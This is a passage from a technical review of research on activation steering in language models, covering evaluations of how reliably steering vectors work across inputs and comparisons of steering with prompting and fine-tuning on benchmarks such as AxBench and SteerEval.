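In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 on explainability, a neighbouring field that aims to show how a model behaves and why it produces its outputs. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the content of each paper.

| What the paper does, as classified by the language model | Share of 617 papers |
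|---|---|
| Proposes a new explainability method | 77% |
| Claims to test whether explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Includes a study with human users | 11% |
| Formally defines an explainability objective | 11% |

These figures aren't specific to steering. The sample probably includes some steering papers, since 19% of it concerns mechanistic interpretability, but it wouldn't include a paper that presents steering purely as a way to control a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues also mainly criticize methods that claim to be useful to the people who receive their explanations. They exempt research whose main goal is to understand a model's internals, which includes much steering work.

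The smaller percentages are the least certain. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 97%. If the model wrongly answered yes for 5% of the papers that lack a user study, those mistakes would account for nearly half of the 11%.

The 77% is more robust, and it can be compared with the steering survey, where 60 of the 87 papers, or 69%, mainly tried to improve the methods. The definitions differ, because a paper can propose a method without making that its main aim. But these numbers are no evidence that steering researchers focus more on new methods than explainability researchers do.

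### Why more papers need not mean weaker papers

Suppose that a quarter of steering papers have a serious flaw every year. Going by the abstract counts, there would be 7 flawed papers in 2023 and 47 in 2025. A reader would come across almost seven times as many flawed papers and might reasonably think that standards had collapsed, even though the average paper was as good as before.

To find out whether standards fell, someone would have to grade steering papers from different years against the same checklist, preferably without knowing the year. Based on the survey's criticisms, the checklist could cover whether a paper compares steering with a prompt, shows how results vary between inputs, and reports the effect on general capabilities.

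To show that steering research is worse than other research, we would need to compare it with other work, such as prompting papers from the same conferences and years. The survey's 35% isn't enough, because there is no matching figure for prompting papers. To show that low cost causes the flaws, we would need to compare cheap and expensive projects by people with similar experience. Newcomers do a lot of the cheap work, so their inexperience could explain the flaws equally well.

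Such a study would be practical. Detecting a difference between 35% and 50% on one checklist item takes about 170 papers in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, and there were 188 steering abstracts in 2025. An audit of overclaiming in 186 papers, described in a later section, is closer to such a study than any of the counts are.

The answer would also depend on which papers the study included. Conference counts leave out most student projects, which usually appear as workshop papers, preprints or blog posts. These are the papers critics of low-cost research have in mind. Wehner and colleagues include preprints and workshop papers, so their set of 87 papers is closer to what a reader finds online, but it mixes work that passed full peer review with work that nobody reviewed.

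Workshops add many papers of uneven quality. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for December 2026, and it typically lets each workshop advertise its own call for papers. Researchers often use workshops to get comments on unfinished work, so a missing baseline matters less there than in a final publication, as long as the paper doesn't claim too much.

A careless count can also include the same study twice. Tan and colleagues presented their work on the reliability of steering vectors at an ICML workshop in 2024 and again at NeurIPS later that year. The CAA paper is even easier to count twice, because Ostermann and colleagues cite it under both of its first author's surnames.

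Citation counts can't show which papers are sound. A later paper may cite CAA because it uses the method, treats it as a baseline to beat, or reports problems with it, as the critical re-test by Tan and colleagues does. Each of these adds one to the total. Wehner and colleagues observe that papers often compare new methods only with early ones that others have since surpassed, which keeps the early papers' citations rising. They also started their search from the founding papers and collected work that cites them, so those papers are bound to look influential within the survey.

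Authors don't always check their references, either. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, examined more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found citations that appeared to be invented by AI in at least 53 of them. Goldman reports that at least three people had reviewed each of those papers before it was accepted. The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and that an author may only have asked a language model to format a partial citation.

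## Repeated tests of whether steering works on every input

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering on each input separately and found that, for several behaviours, it had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Later tests on the same model had similar results. Researchers have also begun to predict which vectors will fail, although most predictions concern whole behaviours rather than single inputs.

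### How an average hides failures

Suppose that a vector has a steerability of 2 on six inputs and −1 on four others. The average is

(6 × 2 − 4 × 1) / 10 = 0.8

Two steering vectors could have the same average steerability of 0.8 over ten inputs, even if one scores 0.8 on every input and the other moves behaviour the wrong way on four of them.

Testing on more inputs makes the average more precise, but the average still doesn't show how the effect varies between inputs. With 500 inputs in the same proportions, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 0.67 to 0.93. A researcher could correctly report a positive average effect that is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 200 of the 500 inputs.

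Tan and colleagues call an input anti-steerable if its slope is negative. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would push roughly half of the inputs each way, so an anti-steerable share of 50% is about the worst result. The measure also counts tiny changes. If steering lowers the logit difference from 5 to 4.9, the probability of the behaviour-matching answer falls only from 99.33% to 99.26%, but the input counts as anti-steerable just like one where the model switches its answer.

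### The test on 40 datasets

Most of the questions came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of over 100 datasets, each with 1,000 questions written by a language model. The datasets cover topics such as political views, moral philosophies, personality traits and attitudes to being shut down. Tan and colleagues picked three persona datasets at random from each category, so they couldn't favour behaviours that steer well, and added the datasets used in the original CAA experiments, for a total of 40.

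They built each vector from 40% of a dataset, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining 50%. Most behaviours therefore had about 500 test questions, ten times as many as in the CAA paper. They calculated the slope for each question in both Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

Steering worked well for some behaviours. For one kind of corrigibility, accepting a new goal that is neither more nor less dangerous than the old one, most questions had slopes near a high median. Datasets with a low median often had two separate clusters of questions, as the myopic reward dataset did. In some of these datasets, one cluster had negative slopes.

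Two clusters suggest that something other than the behaviour determines which way steering moves the answer to a question. Tan and colleagues found two such factors, the letter of the answer that matches the behaviour and, in datasets with yes-or-no answers, whether that answer is "Yes". Most datasets were easier to steer towards "Yes". The letter that was easier to steer towards varied, and for the corrigibility dataset it was B.

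This happened even though the training data contained equal numbers of each letter and each word. In the earlier worked example, balancing the data this way removed the letter's contribution from the vector, but it can't make the model's later layers respond equally to the vector when the matching answer is A and when it is B. The problem is also different from a fixed bias toward answering A. Such a bias would shift the logit difference by the same amount at every multiplier, leaving the slope unchanged, so correcting it wouldn't fix the problem.

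In some datasets these two factors explain much of the variation between questions. In others, most of the variation remains unexplained.

Poor settings don't seem to have caused the failures. Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the worst datasets, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Changing the range of multipliers didn't alter the overall pattern either. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may be too small or too poor, that the model may not represent some behaviours as a single direction, or that what people call one behaviour may be several separate ones to the model. They didn't test which of these explanations is correct.

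### When the prompt changes

People will often use a steering vector with prompts unlike those it came from. To test whether the vectors still work, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt, which holds the model's general instructions, or before the user's question. For a dataset on whether the model believes humans are watching it, one version added "You believe you are being watched by humans." They then rescaled the vectors to equal length and used vectors from one prompt setting in another.

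The vectors that worked best in the original setting also tended to work best in the new ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average in the new settings, particularly for Qwen. Vectors that failed in the original setting generally failed in the new ones too. This raised the correlations, so they don't measure only how well good vectors carry over.

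Steering vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer was weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues consider this pattern a problem for practical use, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

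The same datasets also tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The choice of behaviours and questions may therefore affect a paper's results more than the choice of model.

### What multiple-choice scores miss

These results all come from multiple-choice questions, although steering is mainly of interest for free-form text. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that evaluations should have four properties that many lack:

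- The test should resemble the intended use, which normally means free-form text.
- It should consider the probabilities the model gives to different words, as well as the words it happens to produce.
- Scores should be comparable between behaviours. Counting wedding words works for a wedding vector, but no list of words identifies corrigibility.
- The test should compare the steered model with the unsteered one, especially where the unsteered model doesn't already show the behaviour. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that most existing measures do this.

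They illustrate the second property with a prompt that offers a new car now or a better one in a year and ends "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". Adding the myopia vector had a large effect on Llama-2-7B-chat that the printed answer, "latter", didn't show. The steered model gave "latter" and "immediate" the same probability, 39%, whereas none of the unsteered model's ten most likely next words was myopic.

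For the first property, Pres and colleagues told the model in its system prompt never to let a user change it, then added the corrigibility vector and asked it to accept a more formal tone. When the question offered answers (A) and (B), the model chose to accept, but without the choices it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. This striking contrast rests on one sampled answer in each format, and the myopia example shows how misleading one sample can be. They also don't show the unsteered answers.

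A gap is likely because a multiple-choice score depends on two tokens at one position, whereas in free-form text a model can hedge, decline or change the subject. The score can also stay the same when the model breaks down completely. If the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 30%, the logit difference is ln 2, or about 0.69. If steering damages the model so that A gets 0.6%, B gets 0.3% and nonsense tokens get the rest, the logit difference is still 0.69. Tan and colleagues checked that A and B were consistently the two most likely tokens, which makes this case unlikely in their experiments. But a model can choose a sensible letter and still write poor text a hundred tokens later, especially if the vector is applied to every new token.

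Multiple-choice scores can understate the effect of steering as well as overstate it. The CAA paper's sycophancy vector, for instance, looked worse in multiple choice than in open-ended generation. Tan and colleagues justify using multiple choice by citing earlier findings that the two kinds of score generally agree.

### A lower estimate of CAA's effects

Pres and colleagues propose a measure that avoids multiple choice and subjective ratings. For each of 50 open-ended prompts per dataset, GPT-4 wrote text that matched the behaviour and text that opposed it. The team then measured the likelihood that Llama-2-7B-chat assigned to each text with and without steering, on a rescaled logarithmic scale. They used the published CAA vectors for layer 13 at a multiplier of 2, and also tested inference-time intervention.

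They were most interested in cases where the unsteered model did badly, so the figures below are separate averages for the half of the matching texts that were least likely under that model and the half of the opposing texts that were most likely. Both averages should be positive if the vector is effective.

| Intervention | Rise for matching text | Fall for opposing text |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | 0.06 | 0.07 |
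| CAA, hallucination vector subtracted | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| CAA, corrigibility vector added | −0.001 | 0.04 |
| CAA, myopia vector added | −0.03 | 0.05 |

Subtracting the hallucination vector worked, mainly by making false statements less likely. The corrigibility vector didn't make corrigible answers more likely. The myopia vector made both myopic and far-sighted text less likely. It reduced the likelihood of far-sighted text more, so the model's relative preference still moved towards myopia. A multiple-choice score would show that shift but not the general decline.

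Pres and colleagues conclude that CAA performs worse than earlier work reported, but their results support a more limited conclusion, that its success depends on the behaviour and on what one measures. Their scores aren't on the same scale as the original CAA scores, and with 50 prompts the smallest differences could easily be noise. The measure also comes only partway to testing free-form text, because GPT-4 writes the answers instead of Llama, and they acknowledge that its texts may be unlike anything Llama would produce.

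### Seven ways to build the same vector

Perhaps the standard CAA prompts don't bring out the behaviour strongly enough. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by varying three features of the training prompts. A prompt could end with the answer letter, begin with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or include five example questions with answers. Seven of the eight possible combinations are usable, because without any of these features nothing would distinguish a positive example from a negative one.

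They built a vector of each type for each of 36 datasets of the same kinds, with 250 training examples and 500 test questions per dataset. Averaged over the datasets, all seven types moved the model in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. But the vectors moved the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the type. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

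The study by Braun and colleagues usefully repeats the earlier result but is hardly independent of it. Braun and colleagues followed Tan and colleagues' choice of datasets and used Llama-2-7B-chat at layer 13. David Krueger of the University of Montreal co-authored both this paper and the one by Pres and colleagues. The agreement makes it unlikely that a coding error or an unlucky sample explains the result, but it adds little evidence about other models.

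*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the first author's master's thesis, describes the same experiments in more detail. Collecting more pairs would probably not help, since for most datasets a vector built from 150 pairs pointed in almost the same direction as one built from 500.

The thesis also compares which datasets and which questions each type of vector could steer. The types mostly worked on the same datasets, with correlations often above 0.8. Their results on individual questions were much less similar, and vectors built from the five examples alone even had negative correlations with many of the others. Braun concludes that unreliability mainly comes from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training data can't solve it. The dataset correlations support this. But if one vector fails on a question that another steers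 correctly, at least some of the failures must depend on how the experimenter built the vector.

Braun also cites a 2024 comparison by Brumley and colleagues, who found similarly uneven results with two kinds of steering vector other than CAA.

### Predicting which vectors will fail

The activations used to build a steering vector can help predict whether it will work. Braun and colleagues tested two measures that don't require any steering.

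One is directional agreement. If the differences between paired activations point in similar directions, their average represents them well. Braun and colleagues measure this by taking the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

In the earlier worked example, the differences were (2, 4), (4, 4), (0, −4) and (2, −4), and the vector was (2, 0). Their cosine similarities with the vector are 0.45, 0.71, 0 and 0.45, with an average of 0.40. Disagreement among the differences also shortens the vector, because opposing parts cancel. The four differences have an average length of 4.65, 2.3 times the length of the vector. In Braun's thesis, this ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable.

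The other measure is d′, the separation between positive and negative activations that Hundia and colleagues use to rank layers. The two groups didn't overlap at all in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones.

Both measures predicted larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, and Braun reports that these rank correlations are statistically significant. But with only 36 datasets, any rank correlation above about 0.33 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a correlation of 0.33 would explain only a tenth of the variation in the rankings. Significance alone therefore doesn't show that the predictions are accurate enough to rely on. Finding a correlation across 36 datasets is also easier than setting a threshold in advance and correctly predicting the results on new ones.

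*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) compares measures of directional agreement, separation relative to spread, and the shape of the groups of activations. It reports that simple measures of separation correlate consistently with steerability across several model families, even after controlling for the main confounding factors. This makes it less likely that Braun's result is specific to Llama-2-7B-chat.

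It is less clear whether poor agreement causes the failures. Braun describes the evidence as correlational. In the same thesis, adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely. With an instruction and no answer letter, as few as ten pairs were usually enough to produce a stable vector. But these vectors didn't steer more reliably than the standard ones. The same instruction comes before every positive example, so the differences may mostly reflect the instruction. Agreement is probably useful for comparing datasets built in the same way, but a change that raises agreement won't necessarily improve the vector.

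Braun also found little or no overlap between the positive and negative activations along directions found by two standard classifiers, even for datasets that steer badly. But Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations that each classifier learned from, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers. When there are more numbers per example than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The separation therefore doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that averaging just misses the right direction.

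All of these measures describe a dataset as a whole and can't identify which questions will go wrong. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* attempts the harder task of using a model's internal activations to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether a particular steering attempt will succeed. It does this partly because a fixed multiplier can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. A reliable prediction would let a user adjust the multiplier or abandon steering for that input. The inconsistent free-form predictions of Hundia and colleagues suggest that reliable prediction is difficult.

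### Cherry-picking as a statistical problem

Researchers can also unintentionally make steering look reliable by trying many settings and reporting the best. Testing seven multipliers at each of Llama-2-7B-chat's 32 layers gives 224 settings.

Suppose that steering does nothing, and that under every setting the model has a 50% chance of showing the behaviour on each of 50 test prompts. The standard error of a score is

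√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071

This gives a 95% margin of about ±14 percentage points. About seven of the 224 settings (3%) would score 64% or higher by luck. If the settings were independent, the best one would have a roughly even chance of scoring at least 70%. A paper that reported only the best setting would appear to have found a substantial effect.

In real experiments, the settings aren't independent, because they use the same prompts, neighbouring layers have similar activations, and a multiplier of zero gives the unsteered model at every layer. This makes the inflation smaller than in the example, but hard to calculate.

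The solution is to choose the setting on one group of prompts and test it once on another. A setting that did best only by luck should then score about 50%. The second group also needs to be large. With 500 prompts, as in the tests by Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues, the margin of error falls to about ±4 points. Comparing the steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts can reduce it further, because some of the variation between prompts cancels out.

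Held-out prompts don't correct the bias from selecting behaviours after seeing the results. In Braun's thesis, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way in the six most steerable datasets, compared with 29% to 43% across all 36. A paper about only those six could use a validation set and 500 test questions for each, and still make steering seem two or three times as reliable as it is across all 36. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the behaviours before running the experiment or by reporting every behaviour they tested.

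Printed examples have the same weakness. If steering shifts the output the wrong way on a third of inputs, three examples drawn at random have about a 30% chance of all shifting the right way. For ten examples, the chance is under 2%. Readers would learn much more from ten random outputs, each printed next to its unsteered version, than from the three best ones, and printing them would take the researcher almost no extra work.

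### What a quick check can establish

The same evidence also helps defend small steering experiments. Vectors that work in one prompt setting usually keep working when the instructions change, so a researcher can judge whether a vector is worth using without testing every possible prompt. A quick test on ordinary prompts will rule out many bad vectors.

A small test is enough if the difference between vectors is large. With 50 inputs, the margin is about ±8 points for an anti-steerable share of 10% and about ±14 points for a share of 40%. These ranges don't overlap, so an experiment that a student can run in an afternoon can distinguish a fairly reliable vector from a poor one, if it counts the inputs that move the wrong way. Braun's measures of agreement and separation can rule out some candidates before this test, because the activations are already available.

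The defence has limits. Tan and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt but kept the multiple-choice questions, so their correlations don't show that a vector that works on multiple choice will also work in conversation. Someone who wants to steer conversations should run the quick check on conversations. The correlation was also clearly lower for Qwen than for Llama, and in both models some vectors transferred much better or worse than expected from their original scores.

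The acceptable failure rate depends on the purpose. A vector that moves 10% of inputs the wrong way may be good enough for changing a chatbot's tone or studying what a direction in the model does. It would be a poor safeguard against dangerous answers, because a user could keep trying until the steering failed.

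## Comparisons of steering with prompting and fine-tuning

Even a steering vector that works on nearly every input has little practical value if a written instruction works better. Most steering papers up to 2024 didn't compare the two, and those that did each used their own concepts and scores. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues released AxBench, which tests prompting, fine-tuning and eight steering methods on the same concepts with the same LLM judge. Prompting scored highest. Some later steering methods match or beat it, but most of them add training, which takes more compute than averaging and subtracting activations alone.

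### How AxBench scores a method

The concepts in AxBench come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to split a model's activations into thousands of features, each active only rarely. Every feature has a direction, which an experimenter can add to the residual stream like any other steering vector. A language model labels each feature based on texts that activate it; a typical label is "Golden Gate Bridge". Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of four layers in two instruction-tuned models: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

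Each concept comes with 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them by working the concept into answers to ordinary requests. The Gemma model to be steered wrote the other half, which are plain answers to other requests. Fine-tuning uses only the first half, and the standard SAE method uses neither, because its features already exist.

Of the ten test requests for each concept, five are used to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other five to compute the score. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes before the request. Prompting has no strength to adjust, so its score comes from a first attempt.

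The judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it responds to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of (2, 1, 2) have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so (2, 0, 2) scores 0 although its ordinary average is 1.33. An answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question therefore scores 0, the same as gibberish.

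With these ratings, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since every nonzero score is at least 1, a method that averages 0.24 must have scored 0 on at least 76% of its answers.

### What AxBench found

These are the average scores for the main methods:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
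| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

LoRA trains a small add-on to the parameters. LoReFT trains a small module that edits activations, and Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. Because full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, they ran it on only 20 concepts per setting and only on the smaller model. ReFT-r1, which they introduced with the benchmark, uses gradient descent to find a single steering direction.

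Prompting averaged 0.71 on the 2B model, about the same as LoReFT, and 1.07 on the 9B model, far ahead of LoReFT. Its score presumably rose because the larger model follows instructions better. Difference-in-means averaged 0.24 on both models. SAE features did even worse, scoring 0 on at least 83% of answers.

The same vectors were much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. A second test measured how well each method distinguished texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Difference-in-means ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a language model that rated the texts directly (93%). A linear probe detected concepts equally well but was one of the worst methods for steering.

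AxBench's setup probably put difference-in-means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the texts without it, so subtracting the averages also captures differences between the two models' writing. CAA avoids this by using the same question on both sides of each pair. AxBench also used fixed layers, and difference-in-means scored about twice as high at the earlier layer of each model as at the later one, so a search over layers might have found a better one.

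### Training a vector to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat prompting as a kind of steering. They take an answer that a model wrote under an instruction, run it through the model with and without the instruction, and subtract the activations to find what the instruction added at each token. A standard steering vector adds the same amount at every token, but with sycophancy instructions in Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

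They therefore built a method that calculates the strength separately for each token. It replaces an activation h with

h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

where z is the steering direction, w and b determine how strongly to steer at this token, and α is an overall multiplier. Gradient descent finds z, w and b for every layer, so that the steered activations come as close as possible to those that the instruction produced.

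Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on AxBench's own concepts for layer 20 of each model, using the original scoring script. Their results are the only ones discussed here that can be placed directly beside the original table, from which they took the scores for prompting and difference-in-means:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
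| Trained vectors, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors with token-specific strength, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The full method beat prompting on both models, though only narrowly on the larger one. HyperSteer, an earlier trained method, had already slightly outscored prompting, with 0.742 and 1.091. The advantage over prompting came from including the concept more fully, but on the 2B model the answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

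The table also shows that most of the improvement comes from training the vectors and steering every layer, while token-specific strength adds less than 0.1 on either model. On AxBench, then, the fixed strength of ordinary steering seems to matter less than how the experimenter obtains the vector.

The trained method also did well on personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts, and compared the methods at the steering strength where steered text was as coherent as prompted text. On Qwen2.5-7B, the trained method scored 83.9 out of 100 for showing the trait, against 71.6 for prompting and 34.8 for difference-in-means. On the two Llama models, it beat prompting by a point or less.

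Prompting was better for some formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them with a prompt and at most 71.9% with steering alone. Some of these instructions contain a detail such as the number of sections, which a single vector for "multiple sections" can't specify. Combining prompting and steering often worked best. On Mistral-7B, adding a trained single-layer steering method to the prompt raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5% but lowered the coherence rating from 81.5 to 75.5.

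These results don't strengthen the case for the afternoon experiment, since difference-in-means still performs far worse. The trained method also needs examples of the desired behaviour to train on. In the personality tests, these were the model's own answers to prompts, with the unsuccessful ones removed. That filtering may help the method outperform the average prompted answer, but someone must first find a prompt that works at least some of the time.

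### A better choice of SAE features

Wu and colleagues blamed the SAEs' poor scores partly on their labels, which often describe individual words rather than broader ideas. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen responded to this problem in *Steering LLMs?* by using human-tagged data to label the features.

They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and tested whether a high share predicted a tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little estimated effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.

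They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 and scored the answers with AxBench's method. On several forums, the chosen features came close to LoRA's AxBench score, which is about 0.6 for this model. SAE features had scored less than 0.2 in the original test. The chosen features still did worse than prompting overall, but the gap nearly disappeared on the concept rating alone, so their remaining problem was mostly damage to fluency and relevance.

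Some printed answers show how this damage affects the score. With a "China" feature active, the model recommended Beijing's Forbidden City to someone who had asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The answer scored the full 2 for the concept but 0 for following the instruction, and therefore 0 overall. With an "Alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a reminder to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. The judge also appears to have made mistakes, such as giving 0 for the concept "spain" to an answer containing a code comment in Spanish.

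The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't run it on their own topics. AxBench sampled its labels at random, while they selected features that already matched a common topic. Prompting scored higher on their topics than on the AxBench labels, which suggests that the topics are easier, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

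There is good evidence that the choice of feature matters. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original machine-written labels, so easier topics can't explain the whole improvement. But the approach didn't work well on Llama-3.1-8B, where the experiments used a different set of SAEs.

### Removing topic and style from the vector

Difference-in-means has a similar problem with unwanted content. If most of the texts that show a concept also share a topic or a writing style, the vector will contain that too. An October 2026 method removes much of this without gradient descent. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, build each vector from the texts for many concepts at once:

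1. Average the activations for each concept, then take the average of those averages. Subtract this overall average from the target concept's average.
2. Measure how far the target concept's activations spread from the overall average in each direction. Subtract the typical spread of the other concepts in the same direction, multiplied by a weight r.
3. Keep only the part of the vector that lies along the k directions with the highest results.

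The third step uses the top k eigenvectors of S_t − r·S̄, where S_t is the matrix that describes the spread for the target and S̄ is the average matrix for the other concepts.

The first step should already help with AxBench's training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples for every concept, so the overall average contains most of its writing style, and subtracting that average removes it.

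Xenos and colleagues tested the other two steps on ten concepts, drawing about 90% of the training texts from a single topic. With the first step alone, the average score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With all the steps, it was 0.543, or 88% of its value on balanced data.

They then compared the methods on 50 AxBench concepts:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
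| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Covariance method | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Prompting | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

The covariance method beat all six of the other steering methods tested, but prompting scored higher on every model. These scores aren't comparable with the original AxBench ones because they come from a different judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, and only a tenth as many concepts as one AxBench setting. Unsteered answers scored about 0.16 in this comparison. If they score about the same with AxBench's judge, then the SAE features, which averaged 0.165 in AxBench, had almost no effect there.

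The covariance method scored higher than prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion for all three models. However, the prompt was a short instruction of the form "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses", while Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering settings for each concept. The prompt was a weak baseline, since it lowered Gemma-2-9B's truthfulness score from 79.5 out of 100 with no intervention to 71.9.

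Twenty-three human raters ranked the steering methods in the same order as the automatic judge, which supports the comparison among those methods. They didn't rate any prompted answers.

In long conversations, steering with the covariance method held up better than a system prompt. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the covariance method, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. An instruction at the start of a conversation may gradually lose its influence, whereas the vector acts on every new token. But acting on every token isn't enough by itself, since steering with difference-in-means fell from 36% to 10%. The experiment also covered only five concepts.

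### Broad traits and exact words

The results also depend on how specific the target is. SteerEval, a benchmark from *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026), has concepts at three levels of detail. At the first level, the model should express a general trait, such as autonomy. At the second, it should do so in a particular way, for example by presenting decisions as its own. At the third, it must use a particular word or phrase, such as "self-authored".

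SteerEval has its own questions and 72 concepts, covering personality, sentiment and features of language. A judge gives three ratings like those in AxBench, but from 0 to 4. Averaging the published scores over the three subject areas and three models gives:

| Method | General trait | Manner | Exact word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
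| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

The averages for each level in the text of the paper are somewhat different, but they show the same pattern.

Difference-in-means did almost as well as a plain prompt for general traits, which many small projects study. This is the best result for low-cost steering in any of these comparisons. The method failed almost completely for exact words. A prompt can state the word, but a vector has to make it much more likely without making the model repeat it everywhere or disrupting the rest of the sentence.

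Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains why prompting does so well on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow. That may be partly right, but SteerEval also has cleaner training data. The two answers in each of its pairs respond to the same question and differ as little as possible in wording, which should give difference-in-means a better vector. Sorting AxBench's concepts by how specific they are and comparing the scores would test the explanation more directly.

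### Fine-tuning with very little data

Steering compares better with fine-tuning when examples are scarce. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) gave each method only ten examples of the desired answers per task. The tasks included writing C++ code, reasoning step by step and translating.

The paper's method, CLAS, first finds a direction from up to 200 prompts, each labelled for whether the concept is present. It then uses the ten full answers to learn how strongly to steer at each layer and token. LoRA and ReFT, a method that edits activations, train only on the ten answers. The labelled prompts give CLAS extra information, although a label is much easier to produce than a full answer.

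| Average accuracy on ten tasks | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAS | 58.3% | 86.3% | 83.5% | 88.4% |
| LoRA | 62.4% | 78.8% | 82.9% | 77.9% |
| ReFT | 65.1% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 84.9% |
| Steering with a fixed strength | 52.5% | 64.0% | 74.6% | 75.1% |

Steering with a fixed strength did worse than LoRA on all four models. Learning the strength made up the difference on three of them, though with 50 test prompts per task the lead on Llama-3.1-8B is too small to mean much. Fixed strengths were good enough for simple changes of style or sentiment, and learning the strength helped most on tasks such as reasoning and translation.

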